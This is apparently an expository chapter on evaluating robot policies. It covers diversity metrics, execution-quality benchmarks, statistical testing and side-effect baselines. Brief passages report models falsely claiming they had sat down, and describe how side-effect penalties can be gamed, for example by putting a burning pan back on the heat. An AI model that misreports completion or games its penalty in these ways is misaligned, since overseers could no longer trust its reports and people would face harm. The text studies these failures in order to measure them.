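Two people who haven't seen the captions can check them by labelling random clips from each group, including clips far from its centre. Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance. If they agree on 85% of clips and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.7. The caption is probably wrong if they agree with each other but not with it, and the group may not be one kind of behaviour if they disagree with each other.

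The policy's own encoder can hide side effects because it learned to keep whatever helps to choose the next action. If a glass at the edge of the table never affected what the demonstrators did, the encoder may have learned to discard it. An episode in which the robot's elbow knocks the glass over would then get nearly the same embedding as one in which it doesn't, so both would go into the same node, and resampling wouldn't separate them. The evaluator needs a second descriptor that doesn't come from the policy, such as the positions of all the objects before and after the episode, contact readings, or features from a general image model. Clustering the episodes within each node by that descriptor would show whether "carry the cup" sometimes includes knocking over a glass.

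## Measures of behavioural diversity

After sorting a robot's episodes into behaviour modes, researchers often reduce the share of episodes in each mode to a single diversity score. That score can conflate three properties: how many modes the policy has, how evenly it uses them, and whether its mix of modes matches a reference, such as that of the people who demonstrated the task.

### Two routes past the sofa

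Let $p_k$ be the share of episodes in mode $k$. The simplest measure is the number of modes that occur at all. Entropy also depends on how evenly the policy uses them:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

The effective number of modes, $2^H$, is the number of equally common modes that would have entropy $H$.

Suppose a robot goes round the sofa in half its episodes and squeezes between the chairs in the other half. The entropy is 1 bit, so the effective number of modes is 2.0. If the robot goes round the sofa in 90% of episodes, the entropy is $0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.469$ bits, and the effective number is $2^{0.469}$, or about 1.4.

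Comparing the robot with its demonstrators also requires the demonstrators' shares, $q_k$. The L1 distance between the two mixes is $\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$, which is twice the total variation distance. It ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 2 for mixes with no mode in common. For a 50/50 mix and a 90/10 mix, it is $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. The table shows four robots whose demonstrators went round the sofa 90% of the time.

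| Robot's mix (round the sofa / between the chairs) | Number of modes | Effective number | L1 distance from demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 90/10 | 2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 10/90 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 100/0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The effective number is the same for 90/10 and 10/90 because entropy doesn't depend on which mode has which share. The difference matters if, for example, there is a vase between the chairs. The robot that never goes between the chairs has lost one of the demonstrators' two routes, but its mix of routes is still closer to theirs than the 50/50 robot's is.

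A policy with more modes can also be worse. At the two forks described earlier, the policy with matched turns has 2 effective modes and the independent policy has 4, but on one of the extra routes the agent carries wet paint onto the carpet.

The count also depends on how many episodes the evaluator watches. A policy that uses 24 routes equally often will take only about 14 of them, on average, in 20 episodes.

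### Distances between episodes

Shares don't show how different the modes are. Two ways of gripping a cup might differ by a centimetre or by whether the cup stays upright. Mean pairwise distance takes account of this, and doesn't require any grouping. If $z_i$ is the behaviour descriptor of episode $i$ and $d$ is a distance between descriptors, then for $n$ episodes it is

$$D_{\text{pair}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j).$$

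The weakness of mean pairwise distance is that it conflates how evenly a robot divides its episodes between routes with how far apart those routes are. Over many episodes, a 50/50 mix of two routes 2 metres apart has a mean pairwise distance of 1 metre. A 90/10 mix of two routes 6 metres apart has a mean of about 1.08 metres, so it appears slightly more diverse even though the robot takes the same route in 90% of episodes.

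It can also miss repetition. Suppose three episodes end at 0, 5 and 10 metres along a wall. The mean distance between them is 6.7 metres, and it is still 6.7 metres if they end at 0, 10 and 10. The determinant of a similarity matrix does distinguish these cases. Each entry $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of two episodes, for example $\exp(-d^2/10)$, which is 1 for identical episodes and close to 0 for very different ones. The determinant is about 0.99 for the three separate endpoints and exactly 0 when two coincide. Researchers usually report

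$$D_{\det} = \log\det(S + \eta I),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the small constant $\eta$ keeps the logarithm finite. A robot with two perfectly good routes must repeat itself by its third episode, so the determinant suits small batches better than long records.

Reporting several of these measures together seems safest. *Stability-Guided Exploration for Diverse Motion Generation* (2026), for example, reports the number of paths, the share of target states they reach, the entropy of the visited states, and the average distance between paths with the same endpoint.

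### From a training goal to a measure

Diversity was a goal of training before it was a common measure in evaluation. In novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, an evolutionary algorithm ignores the task score and favours candidates that behave very differently from earlier ones. This helps when the obvious score is misleading, as in a maze where heading straight for the exit leads into a dead end. Later quality-diversity algorithms also use the task score. One of them, MAP-Elites (2015), divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best policy found for each, so the number of filled cells is a count of modes. Both methods concern diversity across a collection of policies, whereas an evaluator usually wants to know how much a single policy's behaviour varies between episodes.

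In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) use the same formulas to reward diversity in training and to measure it in evaluation. They train language models to act in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. During training, each trajectory earns a bonus for differing from the others in its group of eight. In evaluation, they calculate diversity over the successful trajectories only.

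When the descriptor was the share of moves to each location, the mean pairwise distance in ALFWorld rose from 0.086 to 0.132, while success fell from 91.6% to 90.5%. The rise is weak evidence of anything useful, since the training directly rewarded it. Individual tasks give a better idea of what changed. In one task, putting a spray bottle in a cabinet, both the ordinary agent and the agent with the bonus succeeded in all eight episodes. The ordinary agent took one route seven times and another once, an effective number of 1.5 routes. The agent with the bonus split its episodes 3, 4 and 1 between three routes, an effective number of 2.6.

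Fu and colleagues also tested whether this variety was useful. They picked 15 tasks with two known solutions and made the locations needed for one of them unavailable. The ordinary agent succeeded in 77.9% of episodes, and a version with a larger bonus succeeded in 85.4%. The gain was similar when they instead told the agent to avoid those locations, which is closer to what a householder might ask. Without either restriction, the more varied agent did slightly worse, at 97.5% against 99.2%. Each agent comes from a single training run, and all the tasks had an alternative solution, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

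### Fidelity and success can rank methods differently

A robot with more varied behaviour is not necessarily more like its demonstrators. Petitbois, Portelas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* that entropy is highest when every behaviour is equally common, while people usually favour some behaviours over others. They therefore measure the L1 distance between the histogram of a policy's behaviours and that of the demonstrations.

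Two of their tasks involve a simulated robot arm. In "avoiding", the arm has to reach a finish line without touching any of six obstacles. There are 24 routes, and the data contain four human demonstrations of each. In "aligning", the arm pushes a hollow box into place from either the inside or the outside, with 500 demonstrations of each method.

Plain behavioural cloning (BC) trains a network to predict the demonstrator's next action. ZBC gives every demonstration its own code, then picks one code at random for each new episode and keeps it throughout. WZBC is a variant in which similar demonstrations share training data. The other three methods generate actions with diffusion models, which turn random noise into an action step by step.

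| Method | Avoiding: L1 distance | Avoiding: success | Aligning: L1 distance | Aligning: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 1.917 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.21 |
| ZBC | 0.265 | 1.00 | 0.172 | 0.55 |
| WZBC | 0.482 | 0.95 | 0.552 | 0.81 |
| BESO | 0.901 | 1.00 | 0.472 | 0.91 |
| DDPM-ACT | 0.781 | 0.99 | 0.488 | 0.87 |
| DDPM-GPT | 0.531 | 0.99 | 0.296 | 0.85 |

BC succeeded in every episode of the avoiding task, but its L1 distance of $2 \times (1 - 1/24) = 1.917$ is exactly what an agent gets by always taking the same one of the 24 routes. The success rate does not measure this. In the aligning task, ZBC ranked first for fidelity and fifth for success, while BESO ranked third for fidelity and first for success. BESO would presumably be the better choice for a warehouse robot. If its failures could be fixed, ZBC might be better for computer-controlled players that should behave like people,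 which is one of the uses Petitbois and colleagues have in mind.

A policy can have a small L1 distance without keeping all the demonstrators' methods. When Petitbois and colleagues made the aligning data uneven, BC's distance fell from 1.0 to 0.4. A policy that uses only the more common method would also have a distance of 0.4 if the demonstrators chose that method 80% of the time.

The reference also has to come from the same conditions as the behaviour being measured. In a maze task, ZBC's distance was 0.256 when it started where the demonstrators had started, and 1.556 when it started at random places. It still succeeded in 86% of episodes from the random starts. A robot that starts elsewhere can reasonably go through different doors, so much of the larger distance may not reflect a fault in its behaviour.

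Small samples inflate the distance, as they do with visitation maps. If the demonstrators used 24 routes equally often, an agent that chose routes with the same probabilities would still measure about 0.38 away from them, on average, over 100 episodes.

### Thirty-six players and a trained agent

Some comparisons measure how varied the behaviour of a group of people is, instead of that of a policy. *Moving Out*, a benchmark by Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), is a simulated game in which two players carry objects of different shapes and weights through rooms and narrow passages. The physics is two-dimensional but includes mass, friction and collisions, so the players are embodied. Kang and colleagues recorded over 1,000 games played in pairs by 36 students, and compared them with data from four expert players and from an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

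| Measure | 36 players | Four experts | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean DTW distance between trajectories | 7.01 | 4.64 | 4.36 |
| Variance of DTW distance | 6.07 | 3.03 | 2.50 |
| Entropy of positions | 0.888 | 0.757 | 0.683 |
| Mean pairwise distance with a similarity kernel | 0.899 | 0.744 | 0.626 |

All four measures give the same order, which is reassuring because they use different features. DTW compares the shapes of paths, while the entropy comes from a smoothed map of positions. But the order is hardly surprising, because thirty-six people have more habits between them than four people do. Each student may have been quite consistent, and plots of separate pairs of players show clear differences between pairs. To test whether a trained agent varies less than a person, one would need to compare it with repeated games by the same person.

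Skill may also explain part of the gap. Novices presumably have to back a sofa out of a corner more often than experts do, which adds to the DTW distance. In Kang and colleagues' main experiment, agents trained with the same method as the trained agent here had a completion rate of 0.19, so this agent's trajectories may well include many failures.

### Noise and failure can look like diversity

Behavioural diversity is usually measured only over successful attempts. Otherwise, a robot that twitches at random would score highly, and one that fails in 20 different ways would score higher than one that succeeds in the same way 20 times.

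Entropy alone can favour a policy that nearly always fails. In a task called PushT, a simulated robot has to turn a T-shaped block to a target angle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv, 2025) compares a diffusion policy with one that draws each action from a single bell curve. At one starting angle where both directions are reasonable, the bell-curve policy succeeded in little more than 1% of episodes, but its successes were divided almost evenly between the directions, so their entropy was close to the maximum of 1 bit. The diffusion policy succeeded in over 99% of episodes, with an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

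Sanokowski and colleagues therefore multiply the entropy of the successful modes by the success rate, which gives 0.467 bits for the diffusion policy and 0.012 for the other policy. This removes the absurd ranking, but very different policies can still get the same score. A policy that succeeds half the time, using both directions equally, scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but has an entropy of half a bit.

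Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, divide by the number of episodes instead. If $n$ episodes include successes of $U$ distinct kinds, and $H$ is the entropy of the mix of kinds among the successes, their two measures are

$$\text{ESD} = \frac{U}{n}, \qquad \text{H-ESD} = \frac{2^{H}}{n}.$$

ESD stands for effective strategy diversity. Both measures are 0 if the agent never succeeds, and reach 1 only if it succeeds every time in a different way. Values in between are harder to interpret. For example, an agent that succeeds in all 20 episodes, ten by each of two routes, has an ESD of 0.1, but so does an agent that succeeds only twice in 20 episodes, by different routes. Papers therefore need to report the success rate alongside the measure.

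Ko and colleagues tested language-model agents in three settings. In BabyAI, the agent walks around a grid and picks up objects. In BabaIsAI, it solves puzzles by pushing words around to change the rules. WebShop is a simulated online shop. They counted trajectories as the same if they differed only trivially, such as by turning left and then right again on the spot, or searching for "blue-coated" instead of "blue coated".

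WebShop isn't embodied. BabyAI and BabaIsAI are only weakly embodied, because the agent has a position and can move things, but it reads a description of its surroundings and nothing can slip or spill. Fu and colleagues' settings are similar. In ALFWorld a trip to the cabinet is one typed command, although in Sokoban the agent does see an image of the grid. PushT simulates a robot's contact with an object, so it provides better evidence about robots. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out continuous control and actions with irreversible side effects.

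Their results also show that restricting the measure to successes doesn't remove noise. In BabyAI's simplest task, going to a named object, the model had an ESD of 0.55 before any training on the task. Every trained version had an ESD of 0.30 or less, although all succeeded more often. The untrained model probably wandered on its way to the object, and each detour could count as a new kind of success.

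Sampling more randomly has a similar effect. Ko and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, from 0.6 to 1.5 for a model trained by a standard method. Its average ESD over the three settings rose from 0.31 to 0.39, while its success rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.67, although they describe the change as giving up success to gain coverage. An evaluator should therefore compare two agents at the same temperature.

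Evaluators can reduce noise by defining modes that matter to the people affected, such as which door the robot used or whether it lifted a glass or slid it. They can also check that a small random jitter in the motors doesn't change an episode's mode. Even meaningful variety can lower performance if the combined behaviours don't fit together. Kang and colleagues made extra training data by splicing together parts of different games. A version that ignored whether the two players' movements still matched produced more diverse data but lowered the completion rate from 0.403 to 0.368. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in imitation learning, where more varied demonstrations help up to a point and then hurt.

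### Tasks with one good method

For some tasks, one way of acting is enough, or is the only safe one. For example, variety has little value when a robot takes a hot dish out of an oven.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested this with a surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. A policy that averaged the two demonstrated methods never succeeded, because the average was not a valid grasp. Another policy used only one of the two methods but succeeded in 85% of attempts. In two simulated navigation tasks with 16 routes each, by contrast, policies covered nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of episodes.

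Datres and colleagues also estimated how many distinct actions the demonstrators took from similar states. They grouped the next 10 or 30 actions and ignored groups with less than 2.5% of the total. The average was 1.01 to 1.23 in five common simulated benchmarks and 1.5 to 2.3 in the tissue task, which can be done in two ways. If demonstrators nearly always act in one way from a given state, extra variety in the trained robot is more likely to be error than skill.

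But these averages can hide exceptions. PushT, one of the five benchmarks, averaged almost exactly 1, although Sanokowski and colleagues found starting angles in their version of the task where both directions work. For most angles one direction is clearly better, so the few states with a real choice hardly affect the average.

A reference policy solves much of this problem, because the right amount of diversity is then whatever the reference has. Suppose careful demonstrators always lift the dinner plates aside before putting down a cup, while the robot sweeps them off the table in 3% of its episodes. The robot's effective number of modes is 1.14, against 1 for the demonstrators, so breaking plates would raise its diversity score. Restricting the score to successful episodes wouldn't help, because the cup still reaches the table. The L1 distance does penalise the robot for this behaviour,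 but at 0.06 it is small enough to be mistaken for sampling noise. It is more useful to list the robot's modes that the demonstrators never used, with the share of episodes in each, and to watch the recordings.

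## Benchmarks that score how a task is carried out

A diversity score compares a robot's episodes with one another. Many recent benchmarks instead give several policies the same tasks and record how each one carries them out: how far the robot's hands travel, how smoothly they move, whether it drops things, and how much of the task it completes before failing.

### Path length, jerk, coordination, slips and stages

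RoboEval, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot: lifting a tray, lifting a pot, packing a box, turning a valve, stacking two blocks, passing an object from hand to hand, picking up a book and shelving a book. The objects' positions and angles vary between episodes. People controlling the robot in virtual reality provided more than 3,000 demonstrations.

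Path length is the total distance that a hand travels, and jerk is how abruptly its acceleration changes. If $x_t$ is the hand's position at reading $t$, and $\Delta t$ is the time between readings, the average jerk over $T$ readings is

$$\text{Jerk} = \frac{1}{T-3}\sum_{t=1}^{T-3}\frac{\lVert x_{t+3}-3x_{t+2}+3x_{t+1}-x_t\rVert}{(\Delta t)^3}.$$

Suppose a log records the position of a robot's hand every tenth of a second, and four readings in a row are 0, 1, 4 and 9 centimetres. The hand is speeding up steadily, so $9 - 3\times 4 + 3\times 1 - 0 = 0$ and the jerk is zero. If the last reading is 7 centimetres instead, the sum is −2 centimetres, and dividing its size by $0.1^3$ gives a jerk of 20 m/s³. Dividing by the cube of the time between readings makes jerk very sensitive to errors in the log. An error of one millimetre in a single reading can produce a jerk of 3 m/s³ at 10 readings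 a second and 24 m/s³ at 20. This makes jerk hard to compare between real robots, though simulators don't have this problem.

RoboEval measures coordination by the average differences in height and velocity between the two hands, and treats lower values as better. This makes sense for carrying a tray of drinks, but less sense for shelving a book, which one hand can do while the other keeps still. In all eight tasks, the human demonstrators' hands differed more in velocity than those of ACT, the small imitation policy, although the demonstrations all succeeded and ACT mostly failed.

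A slip occurs when the gripper loses an object it was holding, so a robot can avoid slips by never holding anything. In the handover task, the policy GR00T had no slips but made only 1% of the possible progress.

Stage progress is the share of a task's stages, such as grasping, lifting and placing, that the robot reaches. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) calls this share "task success" and the usual success rate "completion rate", so "task success" can mean either measure, depending on the paper.

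Stage progress is most useful when nearly every episode fails. Three policies never lifted the tray properly, but on average they completed between 35% and 48% of the stages. In the box-packing task, GR00T made no measurable progress in 66% of episodes, while ACT's failures were spread over several stages of gripping and closing.

In the pot-lifting task, the vision-language-action model π0.5 succeeded in 52% of episodes, but its average progress was only 41%. If every successful episode had passed through every stage, average progress would have been at least 52%. Either the stage checks missed some events, or the robot sometimes lifted the pot without going through the stages the designers expected. Researchers could look for unintended strategies in the successful episodes with missing stages.

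### What the 34 of 104 comparisons contain

The most successful policy led on only 34 of the 104 comparisons mentioned earlier, which consist of 13 measures on each of RoboEval's eight tasks. These comparisons are far from independent, because the three measures of path length (for the hands' positions, their orientations and the joints) have rank correlations of at least 0.95 with one another, and the two measures of jerk have a correlation of 0.96.

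π0.5 had the highest success rate on seven of the eight tasks. On all seven, ACT had the shortest paths by all three measures and the lowest jerk by both. That accounts for 35 of the 70 comparisons that the most successful policy lost. Half of the headline result therefore comes down to ACT moving less, and more smoothly, than π0.5.

Some of ACT's smoothness may come from slow movement in failed episodes, which the averages include. In the block-stacking task, ACT succeeded 18% of the time. Its episodes averaged 877 steps and 0.58 metres of hand travel, compared with 84 steps and 0.42 metres for the human demonstrations, so its hands moved at about an eighth of the human speed. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) warns that smoothness is misleading when a failed policy barely moves, and reports the rate of such failures separately.

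The same problem affects comparisons with people. ACT had lower jerk than the demonstrators on all eight tasks, and π0.5 did on six. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the smoothing that learned policies apply and to the small corrections people make when steering a robot remotely. That is plausible, but the human figures come only from successes, so the human and policy figures don't describe the same kind of episode.

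### Two success rates with overlapping intervals

π0.5 succeeded at box packing in 54% of episodes and ACT in 48%, which is consistent with 27 and 24 successes in 50 episodes each. The 95% intervals are roughly 40% to 68% for π0.5 and 34% to 62% for ACT, so they overlap a great deal.

Two policies' success rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. With 18 and 29 successes in 50 episodes, for example, the intervals would overlap, but a test of the difference would be significant at the 5% level. An interval for the difference itself is a better check. In the box-packing task, the difference is 6 points, with an interval from −14 to +26, so ACT could be moderately better than π0.5 or a good deal worse. Fifty episodes are too few to tell whether the two are equally successful. Detecting a true difference of 6 points with 80% probability would take about 1,100 episodes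 per policy.

The difference in jerk is much clearer. π0.5 averaged 27.6 ± 1.4 m/s³ and ACT averaged 6.8 ± 1.1 m/s³, so ACT moved more smoothly over the episodes as a whole. Finding out whether it also packs boxes more smoothly when it succeeds would require separate averages for successes and failures.

### Scoring successes and failures separately

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, do calculate averages over successes alone. They use a process reward model, a network trained on recordings of robots, to estimate from video how close a task is to completion. If this estimate is $\Phi_t$ at time $t$, from 0 to 1, their efficiency score is essentially

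$$\Phi_T \cdot \frac{\max(0,\ \Phi_T-\Phi_0)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}|}.$$

If a robot's progress goes 0, 0.5, 0.3, 1, its net gain is 1, but its progress has moved up and down by 1.4 in total. Its efficiency is the net gain divided by that total, or 0.71. A second score, regret, is how far progress falls below its best level so far, averaged over the four values, which gives 0.2/4 = 0.05. A third score is the share of steps in which progress barely changes.

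They tested five policies on seven simulated tasks, with 50 rollouts per policy per task. The table gives results for three of the policies on the microphone handover task, with efficiency as a percentage. DP is Diffusion Policy, and RDT is a larger model that also generates actions by diffusion.

| Policy | Rollouts reaching full progress | Efficiency, successes only | Efficiency, all rollouts |
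|---|---|---|---|
| DP | 44% | 94.9 | 66.0 |
| π0 | 98% | 88.4 | 88.1 |
| RDT | 100% | 84.5 | 84.2 |

DP ranks first when only successful rollouts are counted, but last when all rollouts are. Ji and colleagues warn that its good score on successes may reflect a "narrow success regime", in which it does well as long as nothing goes wrong but recovers poorly once it leaves its usual path.

This is a selection effect, and it can make a worse robot look better. Suppose two robots each attempt 50 easy handovers and 50 hard ones:

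| Robot | Efficiency on easy handovers | Efficiency on hard handovers | Average over successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | fails all 50 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Robot B is better on both kinds of handover, but its average is lower because it also succeeds at the hard ones. Comparing only the handovers in which both robots succeed ranks them correctly, with 0.97 for B and 0.95 for the other robot. That comparison requires starting both robots from the same positions, and it leaves out how B behaves in the hard cases. Measures of damage have the same problem, because a robot that can deliver a cup only across an empty table will seldom knock anything over in its successful episodes.

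Failures also need to be compared separately. On a task that involved putting bread in a basket, OpenVLA-OFT and ACT reached full progress in only 2% and 4% of rollouts. OpenVLA-OFT's progress peaked at 93% on average, compared with 73% for ACT, but then fell. ACT made almost no progress in 65% of its steps. OpenVLA-OFT probably needs to learn to keep the progress it makes, and ACT to stop stalling. For the microphone task, Ji and colleagues' figures for failures are the same as their averages over all rollouts, so the failure figures seem to include successes.

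All these scores depend on the judge. Ji and colleagues tested judges on 1,800 pairs of moments from recordings, asking whether the later moment was closer to the goal. The best judge was right 83% of the time, and 80% when the change was small. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, general models that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 54% and 47% on small changes, about the same as guessing. Even the best judge's errors matter, because the efficiency score adds up every small change, so a noisy judge makes long episodes look inefficient. *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to real robots, with over 13,000 episodes across more than 150 tasks and an evaluator that predicts quality scores from video and short summaries of the motion.

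### Ten models that could not sit down

Current frontier models also fail in different ways that a success rate doesn't distinguish. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten vision-language models on the Embodied Agent Arena, a set of 1,000 cases that they published in October 2026. In eight of the cases, the model had to steer a simulated body to a seat and sit on it. All ten models scored zero on these cases. The table shows how far six of them got.

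| Model | Found the seat | Came within 20 cm and issued a sit command | Sat down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Astra | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen-27B | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Sol | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Fable | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Fable had trouble finding the seat, while Gemini 4 Argon nearly always reached it but failed at the last step. On one couch, both Gemini and DeepSeek reported that they were seated and stopped. The simulator's check doesn't show which condition was unmet, so the cause could have been the body's pose or its contact with the couch. In VirtualHome, another part of the benchmark, sitting is a symbolic command that doesn't require control of a body, and the same ten models succeeded in 27 of 30 episodes.

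Eight cases are enough to distinguish a score of seven from a score of zero, but not from a score of five. A model that fails all eight may still be able to do the task, since its true success rate could be as high as about 31%.

A separate test required the models to complete five goals in a row with a robot arm. Of 100 episodes, 60 reached the first goal, 40 the second, 25 the third, 18 the fourth and 9 the fifth. The average is 1.52 goals, but episodes that all stopped after one or two could produce the same average. Huang and colleagues report the count at every stage, which shows that 40 episodes reached no goals and nine reached all five.

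### Fewer trials with partial credit

Partial credit can also reduce the number of trials needed to tell which of two policies is better. *Beyond Binary Success*, by David Snyder and colleagues, introduces a sequential test called N-SCORE, which lets the evaluator check the result after every pair of trials and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Checking this often with an ordinary significance test would produce too many false positives, because each check is another chance for a random difference to appear significant.

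The evaluator scores each trial from 0 to 1 and keeps a running total of the evidence, $X$, which starts at 1. After trial $n$ of the old policy, with score $r_{0,n}$, and of the new one, with score $r_{1,n}$, the total becomes

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\big(1+\xi_n(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big).$$

The number $\xi_n$, between 0 and 1, is like the share of one's money staked on the next bet, and the method must set it before the scores are known. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so $X$ doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $X$ ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can stop when $X$ reaches 20 and conclude that the new policy is better, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

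Suppose $\xi = 0.5$. If the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, $X$ grows by half. If both fail, a score based on success alone leaves $X$ unchanged. But if the new policy completed five of six stages and the old one completed two, their partial-credit scores differ by 0.5, and $X$ grows by a quarter. Partial credit therefore makes it possible to use pairs of failures, which are common on hard tasks, as evidence.

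Snyder and colleagues applied the test to existing records of ten tasks, five in simulation and five on real robots. For each task, they tested whether a policy with broad pretraining beat one trained from scratch on that task. The table shows how many trials of each policy were run before the test reached a decision. The success-only column uses STEP, the most efficient sequential test for success-only data.

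| Task | Trials available per policy | Success only | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dump vegetables (simulated) | 200 | 154 | 38 |
| Put container (simulated) | 200 | 169 | 33 |
| Put fruit (simulated) | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Separate fruit (simulated) | 200 | 77 | 18 |
| Turn upside down (simulated) | 200 | undecided | undecided |
| Bike rotor (real) | 50 | undecided | undecided |
| Cut apple (real) | 50 | undecided | 29 |
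| Clean litter (real) | 50 | undecided | 36 |
| Clear counter (real) | 50 | 23 | 16 |
| Set up breakfast (real) | 50 | 15 | 12 |

Across both policies and all five simulated tasks, the test with partial credit needed 598 trials, compared with 1,280 when it scored only success and 2,000 without early stopping. On the real robots, it needed 286, compared with 376 and 500. Partial credit therefore took 70% fewer trials in simulation and 43% fewer on real robots than running every trial, and 53% and 24% fewer than the success-only test. Each count comes from a single sequence of trials, so a repeat would give somewhat different numbers. In a separate ranking of four policies on real robots, the test identified the worst policy after only 18 of its trials, while the others needed about 400 to 500 each.

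The decision comes faster, but it is based on average progress rather than success rate. With enough trials, the test would rank a policy that always completes five of six stages but never finishes (average score 0.83) above one that finishes 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing (0.6). RoboEval's pot task had a similar result, with ACT making more progress than π0.5 (58% against 41%) but succeeding less often (44% against 52%). The test also assumes that trials are independent and that conditions stay the same, which would not hold if the gripper wore down between trials.

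### When smoothness is the wrong goal

Shorter, smoother motion is not always better. A robot should stop abruptly when a child reaches across the table, even though this produces high jerk. *Shades of Success* (2026) compared path length and jerk with people's ratings of robot runs. When the robot had to insert a peg in a hole, scores that rewarded short paths and low jerk had correlations of −0.44 and −0.55 with the ratings, because the raters preferred runs that lined the peg up precisely. For closing a drawer, the low-jerk score had a correlation of 0.54 with the ratings among successful runs. Ji and colleagues considered a score for smooth progress but rejected it because progress often comes suddenly when a part makes contact. None of these measures detects whether a smooth run disturbs other objects. Detecting that requires a separate record of side effects, which some benchmarks keep.

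Most of the benchmarks report averages, which can hide rare violent episodes, though the published intervals sometimes hint at them. In the box-packing task, π0.5's arms hit the robot itself an average of 1.24 times per episode, with a 95% interval of ±1.19. With 50 episodes, that implies a standard deviation of about 4, so a few episodes must account for most of the collisions. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) adds the 95th percentile of jerk to RoboEval's averages, which helps but can still miss a jolt that lasts less than 5% of an episode.

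Having so many measures also makes it easy to find one that favours a particular policy. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) tested whether any of 67 measures, calculated from recordings without running the robot, predicted real success. At the 5% significance level, about three would pass by chance. None tracked success at picking up a part. Five tracked success at inserting it, but only within one family of policies, and these five were so strongly correlated with each other that they amounted to a single smoothness score.

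How a benchmark weights its tasks can matter as much as what it measures. In the Embodied Agent Arena's manipulation tasks, Opus 5.5 beats Gemini 4 Argon 47.8% to 44.0% when every task counts equally, but Gemini wins 47.4% to 44.5% when each of the 13 source benchmarks counts equally.

Evaluators can limit this problem by choosing their measures and weights before the trials and publishing all the results. If they want to stop as soon as any of several measures favours the new policy, they also need a stricter threshold. Running N-SCORE on 13 independent measures and stopping when any reaches 20 could give a false alarm nearly half the time. Raising the threshold to 13 × 20 = 260 lowers the false-alarm rate to at most 5%. Because the evidence multiplies from trial to trial, reaching 260 takes only about 1.9 times as many trials as reaching 20.

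## Benchmarks that record side effects of successful runs

A robot can carry a pot to the table smoothly and by a short path, and still push the toaster off the counter. A benchmark detects this only if it logs what happens to the toaster as well as the pot. Its designers also have to decide which changes in the kitchen to count as the robot's side effects.

### Compared with what?

Which changes count as side effects depends on the baseline, the state with which the evaluator compares the final state. Suppose a robot has successfully put a pot on the kitchen table, and four other things have changed. A candle has burned down by a centimetre. The robot has moved a chair that blocked its way a metre to the left, and its elbow has knocked the toaster onto the floor. The sink has overflowed because somebody left the tap running and the robot drove past without turning it off. The choice of baseline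 determines which of these four changes the evaluator counts.

| Change | Kitchen at the start | Kitchen without the robot | Kitchen after a careful robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle burned down | counts | doesn't count | doesn't count |
| Chair moved aside | counts | counts | doesn't count |
| Toaster on the floor | counts | counts | counts |
| Sink overflowed | counts | doesn't count | counts |

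Comparing the final kitchen with its starting state counts the candle against the robot, even though the candle would have changed anyway. Comparing it with how the kitchen would have ended up without the robot avoids this, but still counts the chair, which the robot had to move. Comparing it with the kitchen a careful robot would have left probably comes closest to what a householder would complain about. However, someone has to define what a careful robot would do, and careful people disagree about whether, for example, it should turn off the tap.

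A poor baseline does more harm when designers also use it to calculate a penalty in training. Penalising every departure from the starting state encourages a robot to blow out the candle. With the no-robot baseline, a robot told to take a pan off the heat before the food burns could reduce its penalty by putting the pan back afterwards. Another option is to compare each step with what would happen if the agent stopped acting then. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) points out that this baseline can favour letting go of the steering wheel when an agent is driving a car.

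### An earth mover's calculation

SafeLife is a grid world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for removing red cells or building patterns in blue squares. Fragile green patterns nearby have no effect on the agent's score.

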